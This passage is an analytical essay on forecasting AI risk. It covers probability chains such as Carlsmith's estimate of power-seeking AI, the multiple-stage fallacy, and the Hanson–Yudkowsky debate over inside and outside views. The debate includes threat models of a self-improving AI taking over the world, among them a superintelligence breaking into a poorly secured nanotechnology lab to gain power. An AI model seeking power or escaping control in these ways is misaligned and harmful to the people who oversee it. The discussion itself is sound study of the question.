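Now suppose instead that there are four ways to build the AI: copying a brain, borrowing its methods, evolving programs, or writing a seed AI. Give each only a 20 per cent chance, and suppose that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all four fail:

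1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

In this case, someone who thinks each route is unlikely should still expect at least one to succeed. This is what Loosemore meant by partly independent lines of argument. If Kurzweil's details are routes of this kind, each one he adds raises the probability of AI.

The chance that at least one of the four routes works depends on whether they are independent. All four would fail if computers turned out to be far too weak to run a mind. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good, giving each route a 35 per cent chance, or bad, giving each 5 per cent. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 59 to 50 per cent. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is 20 per cent.

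A writer who lists a dozen ways for AI to go wrong can also raise a reader's estimate of the risk without giving any evidence. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that listing specific natural causes of death made natural deaths seem more common. Students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58 per cent. When others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, the figures added up to 73 per cent.

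### Nielsen's three steps and Carlsmith's six

Nielsen's range of reasonable probabilities for the Singularity came from multiplying a chain of this kind. A is human-level AI within a century, B is AI that rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, and C is the transformation of the world:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Nielsen allowed a probability of 10 to 90 per cent for A, the same range for B if A happened, and 20 to 90 per cent for C if B happened. Multiplying the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives his widest range, from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent.

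A commenter objected that anyone could lower the total probability by adding a step, such as the machines taking an interest in the physical world. Nielsen correctly answered that if the new step B′ comes between B and C, then p(C|B) equals p(C|B′) × p(B′|B), so adding it splits an existing probability into two factors without changing the total. The commenter accepted the algebra but replied, probably rightly, that people would give each new step its own range of 20 to 90 per cent, which would make the range for getting from B to C 4 to 81 per cent.

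Another commenter thought the formula missed the possibility that the world could change enormously even if AI never became much more intelligent than people, because software minds can run fast and copy themselves without needing years of schooling. If so, C does not require B. Suppose A, B and C each have a 50 per cent chance once the previous step has happened, so that the formula gives 12.5 per cent. If human-level AI would transform the world 30 per cent of the time even without B, that adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5 per cent, for a total of 20 per cent.

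Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this sort in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021). He asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant it to have. Each of his figures assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and acts on its plans | 65% |
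| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

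Small changes to the individual figures can double the result of a chain like this. If the first five figures become 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent (an illustration, not Carlsmith's own revision), the product is 10.4 per cent. No figure has moved by more than twelve points, and hardly anyone can tell a 40 per cent chance of something like this from a 46 per cent chance. The table is most useful for showing where people disagree. Nate Soares of MIRI went through the same six steps and arrived at more than 75 per cent.

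### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argued that multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps tends to give too low an estimate. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50 per cent chance at each, which comes to 1.6 per cent.

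Yudkowsky had previously called this mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", which was also Loosemore's title in 2006. Their objections differed, since Loosemore doubted the experiments and Yudkowsky accepted them. But they agreed that a critic can reach a far too sceptical conclusion by listing the parts of a prediction and pointing out that there are many.

He thought three things went wrong. People ignore other routes to the same result, so they multiply by the probabilities of steps that may not be necessary. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make almost anything look unlikely, including things that happened. The subtlest mistake is failing to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, and so has a better chance at the fifth.

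Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose Trump had a 10 per cent chance of being a strong candidate, who would survive each stage 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise he was a weak one, who would survive each stage about 46 per cent of the time. His chance at the first stage is still 50 per cent. But if he survives four stages, he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance at the fifth is about 73 per cent. His chance of surviving all six is about 6 per cent, nearly four times what Silver's method gives.

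Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. But Silver later criticised himself for it, and said the figure was an educated guess, not the output of a statistical model. The evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy is also much weaker than the evidence from the Linda problem. Yudkowsky offered a good argument and a striking example, but not a series of experiments in which people multiplied stages and got answers that were too low.

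In "Burdensome Details" (2007), he had told readers to be shocked by the word "and". That advice and his later warning about multiplying probabilities can both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because they concern different ways of reaching an estimate. Someone who judges a whole story by how believable it feels is likely to give it too high a probability. If they instead divide it into ten stages and give each one 60 per cent, they will get 0.6 per cent, which is likely to be too low if the stages tend to happen together or if there are ways around some of them.

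Before counting a detail against a forecast, a critic should ask whether the forecast would fail if the detail were false. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario from 1999, an AI breaks into a nanotechnology laboratory with poor internet security. If no such laboratory exists, a superintelligence might still find another way to gain power, so the laboratory is an example and his argument does not depend on it. But his forecast of a Singularity around 2008 required a small team to make his own design work on ordinary computers. The charge of too much detail is fair for that forecast, and it applies better to him than to Kurzweil, whose main forecast did not depend on any single design.

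The general claim that AI is likely to end in disaster is a harder case, because people disagree about whether disaster or survival requires the long list of steps. Carlsmith lists six things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen. Yudkowsky had believed since about 2002 that a superintelligence would be deadly by default, so in his view many things must go right for people to survive. If survival requires six things and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster 74 per cent. A pessimist who multiplies this way can commit the multiple-stage fallacy as easily as a sceptic can, by forgetting that people who have solved the first three problems are probably better at solving problems than expected.

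## Should AI be forecast from past cases or from its own workings?

In September 1998 Robin Hanson tried to get the Extropians mailing list to discuss only Vernor Vinge's version of the Singularity. Earlier discussions had turned into lists of possibilities, and he thought no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress. As an economist, he wanted to know why smarter minds would speed up growth.

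Hanson wrote that some people pictured an engineer whose task was to make itself 1 per cent smarter, repeatedly. If being smarter shortens every task, and this task never gets harder, each round takes less time than the last and the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity within a finite time. Hanson thought the task would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but the rise had not accelerated. Engineers had been getting better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

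He also pointed out that faster thinking might raise output once, by making production cheaper, without raising the long-run growth rate. An economy growing at 4 per cent a year might jump by 20 per cent and then go back to growing at 4 per cent.

Hanson then criticized a calculation from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose computers as capable as people take two years to double their own speed. The next doubling requires the same amount of work, but they now work twice as fast, so it takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years, after which computing power is infinite. Hanson replied that if research worked like this, the past should show it. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computers had not shrunk to match. He added that nobody would expect to halve the doubling time by hiring twice as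 many computer researchers next year.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He said he expected a Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he could build a transhuman AI within five years if he had a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

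Vinge also took part. He rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. He rated no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. But he would not defend any particular timetable, and Hanson gave up trying to organise the discussion around him. Yudkowsky then posted a parody of the King James Bible in which every expert, including Yudkowsky, sees the Singularity in terms of their own subject, and "each of them placed confidence in their own field above all others". Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Hanson were still arguing in much the same way.

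### Two million years of growth

By then they had names for the two approaches, taken from Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan and the obstacles to it. Taking the outside view means picking a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and looking at how those turned out. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an October 2005 message on the successor to the Extropians list, passed on Kahneman and Lovallo's opinion that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill.

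Hanson (2008) complained in the Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity* that almost everyone who wrote about the Singularity took the inside view. His own reference class was the few occasions when the whole world had started to grow much faster.

He had worked out the numbers some years before. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the older estimates come from population, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. The version he preferred had three eras, each with its own doubling time. He added the growth of animal brains as a fourth, earlier case:

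| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Next doubling time if that speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | About 150 times | About 2 weeks |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | About 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column takes one division:

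next doubling time = present doubling time ÷ speed-up

The economy doubled every 909 years under farming and doubles every 6.3 years under industry, about 144 times as fast. Another speedup of the same size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

Hanson was forecasting radical change, since an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the growth would start in one place and belong to one winner.

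The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Hanson's paper has a second model, which adds four growth curves together and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. It includes an extra era from about 1730, when the economy doubled every 58 years, and gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years. Growth then speeds up by factors of about 148, 267, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anything from three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the first model because the 58-year era had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth a transition. That is a sensible reason, but merging two eras can still change the forecast by a factor of a hundred.

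The forecast also depends on the doubling time it starts from. The economy had never doubled in 6.3 years. The model projected that rate for when industry had fully taken over, and the actual doubling time was about 15 years. When Hanson retold the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he used 15 years and speed-ups of 60 and 250, which give new doubling times of three months and three weeks. He still wrote that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", which is probably left over from the older figures.

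The dates vary even more. In the four-curve model, if the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as one of the earlier eras, it would end in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Hanson had already published two forecasts in June 1998. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) extended a trend in savings and projected fast growth in about a century and a half. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) said that the next transition might come within about fifty years. The same careful person made both forecasts by extending historical trends, yet they are about a century apart.

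In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, although in the conclusion, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he called the possibility of such a dramatic change "hard to escape". Later readers have been doubtful too. The reviewers in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* could not say how much weight such trends deserve, or whether to look at the long acceleration or at the slower growth of recent decades. A modeller who joined the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no more useful than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

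The growth record is still good evidence against assuming that the economy will always grow at about its present rate, since growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and then about 60 times as fast again with industry. Two or three jumps are too few to show when the next one will come or how big it will be, and they can't show that AI will cause it. Hanson argued for that separately, saying that most innovations improve too small a part of the economy to cause such a jump. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of American output, so even very advanced nanotechnology would not be enough. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could do most human work would affect nearly the whole economy.

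### Could one team take over the world?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in November 2008, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10.

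Hanson's figure was low partly because, as he read history, the pioneers of each new era had gained less of an advantage than those of the era before. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He suggested three explanations. People had become better at copying each other's ideas, so a new method could spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. They also depended on each other more through trade, so the winner's suppliers also gained. Finally, each doubling of the economy now took fewer generations, which gave the pioneers less time to outbreed their rivals. If a generation is 25 years, foragers had about 9,000 generations per doubling and farmers had 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one.

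Hanson noted that the last explanation depends on how long a generation is. For software, it could imply the opposite. If a program can copy itself in an hour and the economy doubles every two weeks, there are 336 generations per doubling, far more than farmers had. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* noticed a similar weakness in the point about copying. Farmers can watch their neighbours and engineers can take a rival's machine apart, but a company can keep its AI's code on its own server.

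Hanson then looked for a human team that had tried to improve itself the way people expected an AI to. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. Its engineers use the tools to make better ones, and repeat the process. They keep the main improvements to themselves until the company is productive enough to enter most industries at once and "take over the world". He asked readers what it would take to convince them, as investors, that this plan had even a tiny chance.

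Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create a set of rapidly improving tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had chosen what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century, and he understood what people would do with it long before most others. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not even made the team especially fast at improving them. Hanson concluded that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

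Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps people write and share documents, but it doesn't change the brain that has to invent the next tool. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the inventor. This difference is real, and it limits how much can be concluded from one failed project. But Engelbart's experience is still relevant, because if better AI depends on thousands of small insights, an AI working alone has to find them all.

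Hanson also listed fifteen factors that determine how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if rivals can copy each other or need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several of his own, but the two men disagreed about how the factors applied to AI. The most important factor was probably whether AI needs a few deep ideas or many small ones, and in 2008 neither of them had much direct evidence about it.

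### Chimpanzees and a brain in a box

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. He cared more about optimisation, the search for things that do well by some standard, than about how much the world produces. On his account, no such search took place in the first nine billion years of the universe. Some stars lasted longer than others, but a long-lasting star did nothing to make the next one last longer. Then a molecule began to copy itself imperfectly. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, and some of their own faulty copies were better still. The first of these molecules weighed far less than any mountain, so anyone who judged importance by quantity would have overlooked them.

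Nobody could have foreseen this by extending the earlier trend. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have foreseen it either, since an observer at the time would have had no concept of natural selection. So the example shows that extending a trend can fail completely, but not that thinking about causes would have worked better.

His second example was the human mind, which can design in an afternoon what evolution might never produce. But people cannot redesign their own brains, and evolution changes its own methods very little. A self-improving AI would use its improvements to get better at improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this had no true precedent, so there was no suitable set of past cases to consult.

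Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to argue that the results could be sudden. Their lineages have been separate for roughly six million years, about 1 per cent of the time since animals became common. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If evolution did not need a major redesign to produce such a difference, perhaps AI programmers won't need one either. They might keep making ordinary-looking improvements until one takes the program past a threshold. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, whose builders added layers of graphite and uranium until the reaction could sustain itself.

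When Yudkowsky debated Hanson again in person in 2011, he called the scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In it, a small team is working on a program that looks no more impressive than other AI projects. The program crosses the threshold, improves itself, and becomes more capable than the rest of the world before anyone can catch up.

In 1998 Hanson had explained human success differently. He thought language, combined with many useful skills, had allowed people to spread and accumulate inventions across whole societies. On this view, humans surpassed chimpanzees because large populations preserved what their members learned, and a single clever brain would not have got very far. Yudkowsky can answer that a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn to do science, so the brain must matter a great deal. Both are surely partly right. The brain made culture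 possible, but foragers who had such brains still took over 200,000 years to double their numbers. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a modest change in design can eventually have enormous effects, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that those effects will arrive within weeks, or that one machine can achieve them without a society around it.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky's first reply to the growth-era post was a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), in which Plato argues that death is to life as sleep is to waking. Sleepers wake, he reasons, so the dead must return to life, and their souls must be waiting in Hades. He treats this as an outside view and refuses to consider how death differs from sleep. Hanson complained that he would have preferred plain speaking to a parable.

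He got it in November, in *The Weak Inside View*. Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- If every part of a problem is precisely predictable, people can work out a result that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first rocket to the Moon.
- If there are many past cases with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic about them, the outside view works better. Student deadlines, the standard example of the planning fallacy, belong here.
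- If the causes themselves have changed, he thought both methods would fail. The best anyone could do was to think about the new causes and draw loose conclusions where nearly all the arguments pointed the same way.

Yudkowsky called the third method the weak inside view. He had never thought that his theory should make numerical predictions until Hanson suggested, at a conference in Oxford, that they compare it with past growth rates.

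Moore's law was his main example. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be designing the chips. But he objected to Kurzweil's extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. The trend came from engineers thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times as fast took over the work, progress ought to speed up, and he said he would be indignant if it did not.

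Faster minds would not necessarily speed up progress by much. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, one for thinking and one for building factories and running tests. Minds that think a million times as fast would finish the first part in about half a minute, but the second would still take a year. Progress would be twice as fast, so Yudkowsky's conclusion would hold, but this would be nothing like a hard takeoff. He expected such minds to find much faster ways of building things, probably with nanotechnology, but that further claim needs its own evidence. Hanson had warned about such bottlenecks in 1998, writing that even if generating electricity became almost free, the effect would be minor at first because most of the price of electricity goes on delivery.

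In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky was still arguing with someone who continued to rely on Moore's law. He argued that ten years of thinking at a million times human speed would equal ten million years of human thought, and he could not believe that chips would be only a hundred times faster by the end. He admitted that he didn't know how to take the disagreement any further.

He also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth eras did not continue, and Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. Hanson had put the probability of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1 per cent. Assuming such a takeover required the old pattern to break, the two figures imply that even after a break he gave it less than a 2 to 4 per cent chance. That confidence can't come from the growth eras, since it concerns what happens when they stop being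 a guide. It has to come from his beliefs about how innovation works, such as the importance of small insights and the ease of copying. Those beliefs draw on a large body of economic research, but applying them to a new kind of mind means reasoning about how that mind would work, so Hanson was taking an inside view as well.

### Which past cases count?

In 2010 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post on LessWrong. A member called taw had put the Singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, good or bad, and argued that people should dismiss it because no such belief had ever come true. Hanson had chosen a different class and got a very different answer. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", and said that if he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning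 of human design.

| Reference class | Past cases | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| New growth eras | Farming, industry, perhaps foraging | The economy grows much faster and many people share the gains |
| Failed AI forecasts | Promises of thinking machines since the 1960s | AI arrives later than its enthusiasts expect |
| Prophecies of a new world | Religious predictions of the end times | Nothing happens |
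| New kinds of optimisation | The first life, human design | A sudden change that starts in one place |

Yudkowsky complained that people can always find a reference class that fits the outcome afterwards. If an AI takes off in a basement, they can compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they can compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to the prophecies of Daniel.

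The prophecies are the weakest of the four classes. Even if fifty such predictions have all failed, the next still has some chance of coming true. Laplace's common rule of thumb adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/52, or about 2 per cent. That is not negligible when the prediction is the end of the world. The record is also bound to look bad for prophecies of total destruction, because nobody would be left to record a success. Taw's class leaves out changes that few people prophesied, such as the industrial city, which a forager or a medieval farmer would certainly have thought was a new world.

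Failed AI forecasts are more useful, since they are about the same technology and often rely on similar reasoning. In 1993, Vinge cited the complaint that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. That record gave anyone who heard in 2001 that transhuman AI would probably arrive around 2008 or 2010 a good reason to expect it later. But those failures can't show what a smarter-than-human AI would do once built. The classes in the table conflict less than they seem to, because some are evidence about when AI will arrive and others about what happens afterward.

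Yudkowsky's more important point was that the outside view works when a new case closely resembles many past ones. If a student who always plans to finish ten days early has finished one day early three times in a row, a forecaster can ignore the student's latest plan. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. Hanson had only a few growth eras to extrapolate from, and brains, foragers and factories are hardly the same kind of case. The planning-fallacy experiments therefore can't justify trusting his extrapolation over other arguments.

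Hanson thought the post treated him unfairly, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never said that one projection from past growth should end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as two ends of a scale, with broad categories that have proved useful in many cases at the outside end, and more theoretical categories and longer chains of inference at the inside end. He objected that "intelligence" and "self-improving", as Yudkowsky used them, had not proved useful in many cases. He proposed that the two of them compare how well their categories had worked for other people.

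Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to shut down debate, but he thought the June 2008 post had done so. In it, Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next Singularity as an exception, and had said that people like inside views partly because such views let them show off what they know. Anyone who then pointed out a real difference between AI and farming would look vain. This seems a fair criticism of the post, though Hanson had also told readers to keep an open mind.

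Their exchange about aliens shows how the choice of cases can decide the answer. Hanson thought the obvious way to predict contact with aliens was to look at past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson did not instead extend the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and so predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people often choose a conclusion first and then look for a class of cases that supports it. His suspicion also applies to his own choice, because a class containing only the origin of life and human design leads to the conclusion he already held.

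A reader replied that the evidence for outside views wasn't limited to student homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at political forecasting, and that experts with one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky wasn't surprised that such experts did badly, and blamed their incentives. But Tetlock's work is a better guide to AI forecasting than student deadlines are, because politics is complicated and its causes change. It gives good reason to distrust a detailed story about AI based on a single theory, even when the forecaster cannot find a good set of past cases to use instead.

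Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his own AI forecasts, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the lack of past cases does not support the outside view. He quoted someone who said that people must rely on outside views because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff, and replied, "That's exactly backwards." If there had been many takeoffs, he argued, looking at them would be an excellent way to predict the next one.

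Collecting old disputes of this kind and counting how often each side turned out to be right would be one way to settle which method deserves more trust. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2010 post suggested this but had no time to do it. Yudkowsky had tried in 2008 to think of one such case and failed. Nuclear weapons may be an example. Nothing in the history of chemical explosives suggested a bomb thousands of times as powerful for its weight, but by 1939 physicists who understood fission could see that one might be possible, though they were far from sure. By Leo Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, even though he had well-tested theories of physics and could measure the neutrons. Nobody in 2008 had a comparable theory of intelligence, or an experiment that could show how close a program was to Yudkowsky's threshold.

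## What should a small group believe when most experts disagree?

In December 2008, near the end of their debate, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that nobody else did. Yudkowsky expected an AI to gain power far faster than the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would estimate, and he gave Friendly AI unusual priority. Hanson wrote, "If he has such revolutionary clues, why can't he tell us?" He and Yudkowsky later published the posts from their debate as a book.

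Hanson was right about the AI researchers. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of poll respondents thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers, convened by the main American AI association, reported that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale.

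The writers on Overcoming Bias found expert disagreement with their views harder to dismiss than most people would have, because several of them took seriously a 1976 theorem that seems to imply that honest people cannot knowingly disagree.

### Why honest reasoners can't agree to disagree

Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, proved that two people cannot knowingly disagree if they meet these conditions:

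- They share a prior, so they would believe the same thing if they had the same information.
- They both reason honestly by Bayes' rule.
- Their opinions are common knowledge. Each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains the proof with a story about John and Mary, who see a car speed away and argue about its age. Suppose it is common knowledge that John says five years and Mary says three. Now suppose John forgets what he saw and knows only that he is in one of the situations where these opinions are common knowledge. In each of those situations he has good reason to say five, so he should still say five. By the same argument, Mary should still say three. But now they have the same information, and with a shared prior they have to give the same answer, so they could not have disagreed in the first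 place.

John and Mary don't need to explain their reasons, because each person's opinion is evidence of what that person saw. If they keep exchanging estimates, Mary should not be able to predict whether John's next one will be higher or lower than hers. Real people fail this test badly. If John says six years and Mary says three, she can safely predict that his next estimate will be more than three.

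Nobody is a perfect Bayesian, but similar results hold under much weaker conditions. People who are nearly certain of each other's honesty can differ only slightly. This holds even if they have many biases, provided that some part of them corrects for these, as a truth-seeking chief executive might correct for irrational employees. Lack of time is also a weak excuse for disagreeing. In "The Complexity of Agreement", which RationalWiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* cites, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages people need to exchange depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how much they know.

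### Agreeing is not the same as averaging

Suppose two people share a prior of 10 per cent for some claim. They investigate separately, and one ends up at 90 per cent while the other is still at 10. If their evidence is independent, they should both say 90 per cent rather than the average of 50.

The believer has moved from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 81. The sceptic has not moved, so his has a ratio of 1 and favours neither side:

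combined odds = 1/9 × 81 × 1 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 are 90 per cent. The sceptic has nothing to set against the believer's evidence, so he should join her.

This assumes that both of them weighed their evidence correctly. It also assumes independence, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, learning what one of them saw tells you nothing about what the other saw. If they have seen some of the same evidence, multiplying the two ratios counts it twice, and you have to divide by the ratio of the shared part. The believer and the sceptic still say 90 and 10 per cent in every row of this table:

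| Ratio of the evidence both have seen | Ratio of what only the believer has seen | Ratio of what only the sceptic has seen | Answer after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared) | 81 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 9 | 1/9 | 50% |
| 81 | 1 | 1/81 | 10% |

In the last row, the sceptic knows everything that convinced the believer, and has also found an equally strong objection that the believer hasn't heard. She should lower her estimate to 10 per cent. The pair therefore can't work out what to believe from their two opinions alone. They also need to know whether the sceptic has never looked at the believer's evidence, or has looked and found something wrong with it.

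Sometimes two people have all the same evidence, and so nothing to pool, but still disagree because at least one of them has made a mistake. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) uses the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One friend works out in his head that everyone owes $43, and another who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. The first should become much less sure of his answer and treat the two as about equally likely.

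### Are most disagreements dishonest?

People disagree all the time, so they must be failing to meet at least one of Aumann's conditions. Hanson and Tyler Cowen, an economist and his colleague at George Mason University, tried to work out which one. They doubted that lying explained the disagreement, because most people feel that they believe what they say. Ignorance of the theorem didn't seem to explain it either, since people who learned about it went on disagreeing.

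They concluded that the main problem was people's priors. People seem to assume, before they have any evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. If two people each assume they reason better than the other, small accidents, such as their mood when they first heard about a topic, can leave them disagreeing permanently.

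Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because people criticise self-serving beliefs in others, as when a manager picks himself to make an important sales presentation, but form their own beliefs in the same way without noticing. Dishonesty in this sense does not require lying.

Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, had already studied people who want to be Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. If they pass simple consistency tests, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about an average error. Their dispute is not fundamentally about information, because that error doesn't depend on the state of the world.

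Hanson argued that if John and Mary attribute their disagreement to different priors, they should ask where those priors came from. If chance could just as easily have given Mary's prior to John and his to her, she has no good reason to prefer her own. An SL4 member who expected superhuman AI because he grew up on science fiction would have to ask whether his childhood reading had anything to do with how near such AI was. A researcher who doubted that such AI was near after watching AI projects fail for twenty years would be in a better position, because those failures were evidence about how hard AI was to build.

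This theory shows that somebody in a lasting disagreement is making a mistake, but not that both sides are or that they should meet halfway. Some people reason better than others about some subjects, and a few have good evidence that they do.

Even Cowen and Hanson had trouble following their own advice. *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) quotes a comment on Cowen's blog in which Hanson said that he tried to disagree on matters of fact "reluctantly if at all". Hanson then asked Cowen to state their factual disagreements as clearly as possible.

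### Following the majority

In "Philosophical Majoritarianism", a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, Hal Finney argued that on most issues the average opinion of humanity would be a better and less biased guide to the truth than his own judgement.

Someone who follows the majority can still think for themselves. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a later essay on the EA Forum, traced the community's distinction between "impressions" and "beliefs" to a 2008 post by Finney. An impression is what you would think on your own, and a belief is what you think after allowing for other people's opinions. People who confuse the two will combine their opinions badly. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example moves from 10 to 50 per cent only to be polite. A third person who hears 90 and 50, and assumes both are impressions, will think the sceptic has found evidence of his own, and will end up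 at 99 per cent.

In 2006 Yudkowsky had described a stronger form of deference, which he called the Modesty Argument. If two people still disagree after laying out their arguments, each treats the other's stubbornness as evidence and keeps moving towards the other's view until they agree. Yudkowsky didn't think this procedure fitted Aumann's theorem. Ideal Bayesians agree because they have used all the evidence in each other's opinions, but people who push themselves to agree are copying the result without the process that makes it reliable.

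He also denied that the two sides are always in the same position. He argued that people who are awake can know they are awake, even though dreamers don't know they are dreaming, and that a biologist shouldn't move towards creationism just because a creationist won't give in.

*Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, another Overcoming Bias post, found a paradox in applying the theorem where disagreement is widespread. Most people are happy to disagree, so anyone who defers to the majority should apparently also accept its view that disagreeing is fine.

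### How much do the AI researchers' doubts count?

Yudkowsky thought that experts who had not studied a question provided little evidence about it. When Hanson appealed to the thousands of specialists who had spent decades testing models of economic growth, Yudkowsky answered that their experience was entirely with humans and that their profession had never required them to think about any other kind of mind. If most AI researchers had not thought much about superhuman AI either, they were still at their prior, like the sceptic in the first row of the table, and their doubts provided almost no evidence.

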